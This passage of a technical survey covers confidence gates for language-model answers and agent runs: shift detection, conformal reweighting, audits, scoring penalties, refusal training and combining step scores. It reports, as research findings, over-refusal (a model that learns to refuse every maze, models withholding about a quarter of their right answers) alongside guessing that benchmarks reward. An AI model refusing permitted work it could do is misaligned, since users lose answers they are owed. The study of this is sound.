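Distance is also a poor predictor of errors, because some unfamiliar inputs are easy and some familiar-looking ones are hard. In the tests by Saeed and colleagues, a score based only on distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Adding distance to the learned score made the gates miss their error targets more often.

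Detectors are more useful for changing how the gate works. Saeed and colleagues' system switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the share of simulated streams with more than 10% errors after the shift fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On one set of customer requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% because the stricter threshold cut coverage without making the remaining answers safer.

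Stacey and colleagues changed the score instead, relying on the probe for familiar inputs and giving more weight to the answer's probability as inputs get less familiar. On short answers from Llama 3.1, their method scored at least 0.57 in every setting. It didn't help with long answers, where the probability isn't a useful signal.

A detector can also miss a shift entirely. Saeed and colleagues' distance detector detected a new subject area in 97 to 98% of streams, after about a dozen inputs. But when only the mix of correct options changed, it and the confidence-based detectors detected the change in at most 1% of streams. For example, if refund requests become rare and delivery questions common, each request still resembles earlier ones. A simple test detected this kind of shift in 95 to 99% of streams, after about 36 decisions, by comparing how often the model chose each option with the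 usual frequencies.

### Reweighting the old examples

Conformal methods can sometimes reuse old graded examples by giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. Suppose 10% of 1,000 graded invoices are foreign, but 40% of new invoices are. Each graded foreign invoice then gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each domestic one a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If a gate accepts the same fraction of foreign and domestic invoices, and its accepted answers are wrong 10% of the time on foreign invoices and 2% on domestic ones, reweighting raises its estimated error rate from 2.8% to 5.2%.

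Uneven weights reduce the effective number of examples, which is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² for weights *w*. Here it falls from 1,000 to 500. The method also assumes that each kind of invoice is as hard to read as before, and it can't help if the old sample contains no foreign invoices.

Text rarely comes in such neat categories. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, therefore convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If the classifier gives an old prompt a probability *q* of being new, its weight is

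*w* = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

This takes a batch of new prompts but no new labels.

One study tested 16 open models on exam questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 ordered pairs. The method returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Without weights, several models missed that target on more than half of the pairs. Weights raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, though some pairs still missed the target. The sets also grew, so a gate that accepts only when the set holds a single answer would refuse more often.

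Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on reweighting in *Certify or Refuse*. They consider a developer who has labels only for the old inputs but wants to certify both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage on the new ones. If the developer knows only an upper bound on the weights, then in some cases no valid method can certify a gate that comfortably meets both targets, however much data there is.

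Certification is possible if the inputs fall into known groups and the weights depend only on the group, but it succeeds far less often when the weights must be estimated. In 1,024 synthetic settings, a method given the exact weights certified a gate in 583, while one that estimated them certified a gate in 8. Neither issued a false certificate. On a real shift, from SQuAD to questions about news articles, the second method certified no gate.

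Adaptive conformal methods need no weights because they adjust the threshold after each graded answer. For a 5% error target, the method might tighten the threshold by 19 small steps after a wrong answer and loosen it by one after a right answer, so the adjustments balance only when one answer in 20 is wrong. This requires someone to find out soon whether the accepted answers were right, but the gate is meant to let those answers through unchecked.

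### Auditing accepted answers

In most systems, reviewers see only the refused cases, so they can't directly observe errors in the answers the system accepted. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers, both to detect drift and to collect data for retraining. They did not test this, but we can use basic statistics to calculate how large such an audit has to be.

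Suppose the error rate among accepted invoices rises from 2% to 5%. A company that checks 100 of them at random and raises an alarm if it finds six or more errors would detect the change only 38% of the time. If it checked 300 and raised an alarm at twelve or more errors, it would detect the change about 82% of the time. Either audit would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if the rate were still 2%.

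The audit sample has to be random, because staff who check only the invoices that look odd will miss the confident, ordinary-looking errors that the gate also misses. An audit may find an error only after the payment has gone out, but it limits how long the silent failure rate can stay high unnoticed.

### What the refusal rate reveals

The refusal rate can be monitored without grading any answers, and a sudden rise is worth investigating. If the threshold is fixed, a rise means that more scores fall below it, either because the model is making more mistakes or because the relationship between scores and accuracy has changed. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, refusals at the 0.5 threshold rose from about 35% to 53% on the new datasets, judging by the published rates. After such a rise, grading a small sample can show which repair the gate needs.

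A steady refusal rate is weak evidence that a gate still works, because higher scores can offset the extra refusals that more errors would cause. In the first invoice example, the gate accepted 885 right totals and 15 wrong ones out of 1,000. If the model now misreads 120 invoices instead of 60, and the gate accepts 840 right totals and 60 wrong ones, the gate still refuses 100. But its selective risk has risen from 1.7% to 6.7%, and its catch rate has fallen from 75% to 50%.

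In one run with the larger model, Saeed and colleagues added an option that nearly duplicated an existing one. The gate refused 20% of cases, and 4% of the answers it accepted were wrong. When they instead removed the correct option, so that every remaining answer was wrong, the gate refused only 14% of cases.

### Model updates and changed tools

An agent's gate can fail even if users keep sending the same kinds of request, because the model or its tools may change. Even an update that improves a model's answers can make its old gate worse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trained three open models to answer factual questions more accurately. This often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a probe refitted on the updated model still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

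A model update is one of the easier shifts to handle. The correct totals for the graded invoices haven't changed, so a developer can run the new model on them, grade its answers automatically, and refit the gate before switching over. This only works if the developer controls when the update happens.

A changed tool is harder to notice. Suppose a supplier database stops returning some records, and an agent has to match an invoice to one of the suppliers on the list. If the right supplier is missing, every choice is wrong, as in the test with the missing option. Saeed and colleagues' full system refused only about 40% of those cases with either model, averaged over three runs, and the larger model's refusal rate ranged from 14% to 72% between runs.

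Their distance detector flagged none of these cases, because it used only the request, which hadn't changed. Monitoring how often the model chose each option was the best way to detect changes to the option lists, but it caught only 64 to 70% of them, after about 90 decisions. A developer can do better by checking the tool directly, for example with a daily query for a few suppliers that are certain to be in the database.

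## Getting the model itself to refuse

The gates described so far sit outside the model and withhold answers it has already given. A model can also refuse on its own, either by writing "I don't know" or by choosing a refusal option in the output format. This needs no confidence score and works with closed models. But how often a model refuses depends on how its developers trained and tested it, and most tests reward guessing.

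### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a wild guess scores better on average than a refusal. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares models to students guessing in an exam. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for a refusal. The tenth grades replies to real users, and may still score a refusal lower than a fair reply that contains a false statement.

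The tendency to guess begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can correct this, but developers judge that training largely by accuracy scores, in which a refusal counts as a failure.

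Two of OpenAI's smaller models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked each question as it stood, and then again with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
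| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without it was due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Penalties that set a threshold

Suppose a wrong answer now loses *L* points, while a refusal still earns 0. As in Song and colleagues' scoring of their hospital-database agent, answering then pays only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test should therefore set

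*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a confidence of exactly *t*, the expected gain is *t* and the expected loss is (1 − *t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is also *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the benchmarks people already follow instead of in separate hallucination tests. If the penalty isn't stated, a low one favors models that rarely refuse and a high one favors models that refuse often. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it refuses.

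They also tested how the scoring affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and refuses if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. When the question came with a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With stated penalties, it helped all four models they tested.

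### Do models respond to the stakes?

Stating a penalty only helps if the model acts on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stating penalties of up to 100 points in the prompt. The models could answer or refuse, and in some runs they also gave their confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

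The models kept answering almost everything. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than refusing only above 99% confidence, yet neither the refusal rate nor the stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, refusing whenever its stated confidence was below *L*/(1 + *L*). On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models in their results. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence was therefore somewhat useful, but the models had not acted on it. All ten scores still stayed below zero, the score for refusing every question. One reason is overconfidence. Gemini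 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 0.50.

In a study by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more strongly, refusing more SimpleQA questions as the stated threshold rose. But they still refused too few, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, so it isn't clear why one found a response and the other almost none. Most of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently.

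### Teaching refusal by example

The most direct way to train refusals is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired reply. The developer asks the model many questions, finds the ones it gets wrong, and makes "I don't know" the target reply for those. But these targets reflect what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change that.

Yang and colleagues trained six open models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. When the training examples contained only the decision, the models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. OLMo2-7B kept about 2% in maths and under 1% in science. In the case they followed most closely, the model's decisions increasingly matched the original labels while its ability fell, so it attempted problems it could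 no longer solve.

Training on examples that also gave a reason for each decision preserved more ability, 83 to 91% on average. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, preserved about all of it and led to better decisions. On maths problems, Qwen3-4B chose correctly 87.8% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 79.0% after training on a stronger model's reasons.

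### Rewards for refusing

Reinforcement learning can also train answers and refusals together. TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value *r* for a refusal. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*. Setting *r* to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so one would expect the three versions to answer quite different shares of the questions.

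*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* applied all three rewards to three open models on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, coverage changed in the opposite direction from the one the rewards should encourage. Llama 3.1 answered 45.5% of the questions when a refusal earned half a point, but only 38.2% when a refusal lost half a point.

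A worse outcome is that the model always refuses, or never does. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small network navigating a maze. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and going to an easily reached safe square earned a reward *c*. With *c* at 0.4, the network went to the safe square every time after a few training updates. With *c* at 0.1, it almost never went there. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. Every value tested from 0.3 up led to the same collapse as 0.4.

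Early in training, the network rarely solves a maze, so the safe square is the better choice. But once it always refuses, it can't learn to try the maze again. Standard methods make an attempt more likely if it earned more reward than the average attempt at the same task. If all the attempts are refusals, they all earn the same reward, so the network has nothing to learn from.

For a model that chooses directly between success, refusal and error, the training signal towards success is *p*ₛ × (1 − average reward), where *p*ₛ is the probability of success. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time and *c* is 0.4, the signal is only about 0.0006.

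Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) ln *p*ₛ + *c* ln(1 − *p*ₑ)

The logarithm of *p*ₛ falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps the signal strong. In the same example, the signal is about 0.6, a thousand times larger. In practice, training has to estimate the signal from a limited number of attempts, so the model still learns nothing from a problem if every sampled attempt at it is a refusal.

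The new formula also changes the goal somewhat. Suppose a model solves a problem in a share *q* of its attempts. If *q* is below *c*, the model should always refuse under the original rewards, but under the new formula it does best to attempt the problem (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. For example, if *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, it should attempt the problem 22% of the time, even though it will probably get it wrong.

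The method worked well on competition maths. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five values of *c* at once, adding a sentence to each problem to set the level of caution. These sentences ranged from an instruction to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a US maths contest, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

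That corresponds to a catch rate of about 89%. But the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the setting where it refused least, so it lost at least 15% of its right answers, and at least a third of the remaining answers were wrong. A strict threshold of 0.8 on a calibrated confidence score would leave at most a fifth of the remaining answers wrong.

In the puzzle game Minesweeper, the model could stop uncovering squares to avoid hitting a mine. Rewarding it for stopping even raised its success rate. With *c* at 0.5, it completed 77.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without the reward. With a standard method and the same reward, the model ended up never finishing a puzzle.

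### What happens inside the model

A model can hold information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it scores every possible token. The researchers compared the highest score among tokens that usually begin a refusal with the highest score among all the others. Whichever was higher predicted whether the model would refuse or answer in 97.6% of cases.

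The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the score for answering was higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Both scores are sums of contributions from the components in each layer of the network. To find out which components mattered, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable multiplier. They tuned the multipliers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then pushed them all up and, separately, all down. Only about 5% of the components in a typical model had multipliers that resisted this push.

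Components that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that favour refusing tended to act later, and were often too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering. When the researchers amplified the components that favour answering tenfold, the models almost stopped refusing answerable questions. But even when they amplified the components that favour refusing a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

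The researchers then trained a small network to decide from these components' contributions whether to answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own preference, and it cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 13%. The network is in effect an external gate that reads the model's internals, much like a probe. The questions that the model should have refused all had no answer or lacked the necessary information, so the results may not apply when a model misreads an invoice total that is on the page.

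### Reasoning and AbstentionBench

Models trained to reason often fail to refuse questions in AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises. Nguyen and colleagues write, in a summary of this and similar tests, that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

A smaller rerun suggests that the reward may matter more than the reasoning. Arora and colleagues ran their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench without further training and measured F1, which is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. The model's F1 rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of the same size. So, at least in a small model, reasoning training need not weaken refusals if the reward allows for them.

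### How much current models guess

For current commercial models, the best figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

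If every refused question is one the model would have got wrong, this figure is one minus the catch rate. Let *W* be the number of wrong answers and *R* the number of refusals. The model would then have made *W* + *R* errors without refusing, and it caught *R* of them:

catch rate = *R*/(*W* + *R*) = 1 − *W*/(*W* + *R*) = 1 − hallucination rate

By this calculation, the catch rate is 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 89% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 96% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are upper limits, because the formula counts every refusal as a caught error, including any false stops, where the model would have answered correctly.

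The test can't count false stops, because a refusal leaves no answer to grade. The SimpleQA results give an estimate for GPT-5-mini, since the researchers also made it guess. On the plain questions, it got 20.8% wrong and refused 63.2%, so its hallucination rate was 20.8/(20.8 + 63.2), or 25%, which implies a catch rate of 75%. When it had to guess, it got 76.7% of the questions wrong, so its refusals had prevented about 73% of those errors, close to the first figure. But its accuracy also rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which means that it had been withholding about 27% of its right answers, a loss the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

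A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis's results from around September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably knows few of the answers, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

Knowing more facts does not make a model guess less. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but also had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

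Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and refuses the rest. One more wrong guess would then lower its overall score about twice as much as one more right guess would raise it, so guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If only accuracy counted, guessing would raise its expected score whenever it had any chance of being right.

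### Who sets the threshold

Whoever runs a system with an external gate sets the threshold and can change it at any time. If refusal is built into the model instead, the company that trained the model has in effect set the threshold, usually without publishing it, and a model update can change that threshold.

Users can try to adjust a model's caution through the prompt, but the tests with stated penalties show that this is unreliable. The five levels of caution in Arora and colleagues' model worked better because they were part of its training. Even there, the developer chose the levels in advance, and asking for caution doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. An external gate can add refusals when a model refuses too little, but it can't recover answers that the model never wrote.

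When a model refuses on its own, a developer can still measure its error rate on graded examples and compute the same statistical bounds as for an external gate. But if the error rate is too high, the developer has no threshold to tighten. An external gate can also pass the withheld answer to a reviewer, who may only need to confirm it. If the model itself refuses, the reviewer has to start from the invoice.

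Building refusal into the model could still be worthwhile if it improved decisions about what to refuse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared TruthRL with external gates on the original models, without TruthRL's training, at the same coverage. TruthRL had the lower error rate because it answered more questions correctly after training. It chose what to refuse no better than a gate using semantic entropy did. Of the questions TruthRL refused, 84.3% were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the gate.

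The researchers then trained the models only for accuracy and added a probe as a gate. On average, this combination had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL did slightly better on average. The gate outperformed two other methods of training refusals by 8.1 and 9.4 points.

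Arora and colleagues found the opposite in maths, where their model solved more problems with fewer errors than a model trained to state calibrated confidence, with a threshold applied to that confidence afterwards. A probe might have been a stronger competitor, since stated confidence was the weakest signal in the SQuAD test, although the model in that test hadn't been trained to state it. For factual questions, then, a gate seems to work as well as built-in refusal, or nearly as well, and its threshold remains adjustable. It is still unclear which works better for long reasoning problems.

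## Confidence over a run of many steps

The gates described so far apply to one answer at a time. An agent that handles an invoice may take twenty steps, such as opening the file, reading the total, looking up the supplier and searching for earlier payments. The company needs the whole run to end in the right payment, and a good confidence score for each step is not enough to determine whether it will.

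If each of the 20 steps were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, all 20 would be right in 67% of runs. But the steps share a model, a document and a history, so their errors are usually linked. Depending on how they are linked, the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

### Why step confidences don't multiply

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a small counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. An agent takes two steps, and the run succeeds only if both are right. Each step is right half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated, and the product is 1/4. But if the same fair coin decides both steps, the run succeeds half the time when both are right on heads, and never when the first is right on heads and the second on tails. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can be right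 in both.

For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the missing piece is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

Pr(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's name and an amount from the same blurred scan and gets each right 90% of the time. Both are right 81% of the time if the errors are independent, and 85.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5.

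For longer runs, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough. The exact formula is a product of conditional probabilities:

Pr(run succeeds) = Pr(step 1 right) × Pr(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × Pr(last step right, given all earlier steps right)

In the coin example, the second factor is 1 or 0 instead of 1/2. An agent's ordinary confidence in a step is a different quantity, because the agent doesn't know whether its earlier steps were right.

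The formula also assumes that no later step can repair a wrong one, although agents often retry a failed search or change their plan. One fix is to label a step right if the run can still succeed after it. The product then always holds, but nobody can observe that label while the agent is working. Estimating it is the same problem as estimating the chance that the run will succeed.

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's steps depend on each other by running agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. They labelled a step wrong if ALFWorld's planner showed that it took the agent further from the goal. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of 512 runs. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of no wrong step, but the observed figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the observed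 figure 27%. Multiplying the rates underestimates the chance of a run without errors because errors cluster in the same runs.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect and can matter more. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in each of four steps but gets each right only 80% of the time. If errors are independent, the product of the stated values is 81% while the true chance is 41%, so a 15-point gap per step becomes a 40-point gap over the run. In a test on chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

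### Stated confidence against the step number

An agent can also state, at every step, how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues compared this forecast with a baseline that knew only the number of the current step. They used ALFWorld and HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually take several searches to answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a run would succeed:

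| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts failure well on ALFWorld because successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue to the limit. An agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. Llama's forecasts of success tended to be higher in failing runs than in successful ones, so a gate that relied on them would do worse than one that refused at random.

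On HotpotQA, two-thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so the step number carries little information. The stated forecast did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model, answered the same questions, its forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number did. Stated confidence therefore doesn't consistently beat the step number, a baseline that requires no extra computation and that any developer can try first.

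The forecasts also drifted during a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen's were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. On HotpotQA, the other Qwen model went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth, although its calibration error over all steps was only 0.125. Early forecasts from Llama and Gemini were too high, and all four combinations of model and task ended in overconfidence. A single threshold would therefore be too strict at one point in a run and too loose at another.

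### Combining step scores

Most systems turn the step scores into one number with a simple rule. Suppose the scores for five steps are 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. The first and last are both 0.95, the mean is 0.82 and the minimum is 0.4. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 accepts this run if it uses the first, last or mean score, and refuses it if it uses the minimum.

The minimum makes sense when one bad step ruins a run, but a long run has more chances to produce a low score. The mean depends less on length, but thirty routine steps can hide one bad step. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that sums, maximums and weighted averages of step uncertainty are all special cases or lower bounds of one general expression for the uncertainty of a trajectory, but this doesn't make any of them accurate. On τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, averaging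 token probabilities, entropies or stated confidence over runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested the choice of rule more thoroughly. They used five models (GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) and four datasets: the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, which tests how well models call software functions. They computed three token-probability scores for each turn and combined each score across turns with the first, last, mean and minimum rules. This gave 12 scores for each of the 20 pairs of model and dataset, or 240 results.

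In 91 of the 240, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the score ranked failed runs above successful ones more often than not. Many of these could be due to chance, since some pairs had only 10 to 13 successes or failures to compare. But in 21 cases the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, and 15 of those were on telecom.

The largest change in AUROC came from Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, where Bouchard and Chauhan scored each action by the probability of its text. Averaging the scores over the run gave an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first turn's score, with the same model, runs and token probabilities, gave 0.228.

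A developer needs graded runs to find out that a score is reversed. Flipping the score would then turn an AUROC of 0.228 into 0.772, but the direction doesn't carry over between tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-adjusted probability in a run had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. A gate tuned on retail and used on telecom would keep a worse set of runs than a gate that refused at random.

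More elaborate weighting did not help. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted a published method that gives more weight to steps where the agent drifts from its task or where an action and its result don't fit together. The best version of their adaptation averaged 0.43 on the three τ²-bench datasets, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule. Their data lacked some of what the original method uses, so this result doesn't establish how well the original works.

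Stated confidence is easier to combine across steps. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six rules for doing this on five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models searched the web to answer hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Using only the final step's value worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over 15 combinations of model and question set. This is probably because the model has the whole transcript in its context when it states that value, so it has already combined the evidence.

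### Token scores, self-assessment and repeated runs

Bouchard and Chauhan also compared token scores with two alternatives. For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its last action and estimated whether it had succeeded. For agreement, the agent ran the same task three more times, and a program compared those runs with the original, using the kinds of action taken, the final messages, or a second model's judgment of whether two runs had reached the same outcome.

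| Signal | Extra work per task | Average of the best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 1 model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | 3 runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on final messages | 3 runs, 6 checks by a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on outcomes, judged by a model | 3 runs, 3 model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

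The averages overstate the performance of every signal that has several versions, because they use whichever version did best for each model and dataset. Token probabilities came second to last even with a dozen versions. Self-assessment did almost as well as agreement on actions and used a fraction of the compute.

Neither self-assessment nor agreement between runs is safe to use without testing. On BFCL-v4, the P(True) form of self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models, but on the airline tasks it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. For Qwen3.5-9B on those tasks, P(True) scored 0.36 and judged agreement between runs scored 0.87. For GPT-4o-mini on telecom, judged agreement scored only 0.34. That agent succeeded on 11% of the tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other.

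More runs don't always give a better confidence score. When Li and colleagues ran two of their models eight times on each question, the confidence a model stated at the end of a single run beat all ten agreement measures on both sets of web-search questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, some agreement measures did better.

Outside a test, an agent often can't repeat a run to check its consistency, because its actions have real effects. If the task is to pay an invoice, three extra runs would mean three extra payments. Developers can instead rerun the agent in a simulation, or resample only its next action without carrying it out. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled the next action with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, and the AUROC was at most 0.59. Sampling at every step also takes more compute, since five samples at each of 30 steps means 150 generations.

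### Reading the whole trajectory

A developer with graded runs can train a classifier to learn which patterns matter, rather than choose one rule. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turn the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 features. These cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the run's overall size, such as its number of steps. A linear model converts the features into a probability of success.

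They chose a linear model because graded runs are expensive and their datasets were small. With 100 to 400 runs of short factual questions, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks. The table compares the version that keeps only the most useful features with two simpler scores, the average token probability over the whole run and over the last step:

| Questions | Whole-run average: AUROC | Last step: AUROC | Features: AUROC | Whole-run average: calibration error | Last step: calibration error | Features: calibration error |
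|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.068 |
| GPQA | 0.649 | 0.614 | 0.706 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.102 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.551 | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.031 |

The calibration gains are much larger than the ranking gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.69 to 0.03, but the confidence scores still separate right from wrong answers poorly (AUROC 0.64). Much of that drop probably comes from learning that the agent usually fails.

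The learned weights transfer to similar tasks. A model fitted on SimpleQA had the same AUROC on HotpotQA (0.73) as one fitted on HotpotQA. On GPQA, it scored 0.63 instead of 0.71, and its calibration error tripled. Zhang and colleagues also fitted one general model on seven datasets and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The general model had a lower calibration error than a model fitted on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but ranked runs worse (0.647 against 0.686). For a gate with a fixed refusal rate, the model fitted on GAIA would be the better choice.

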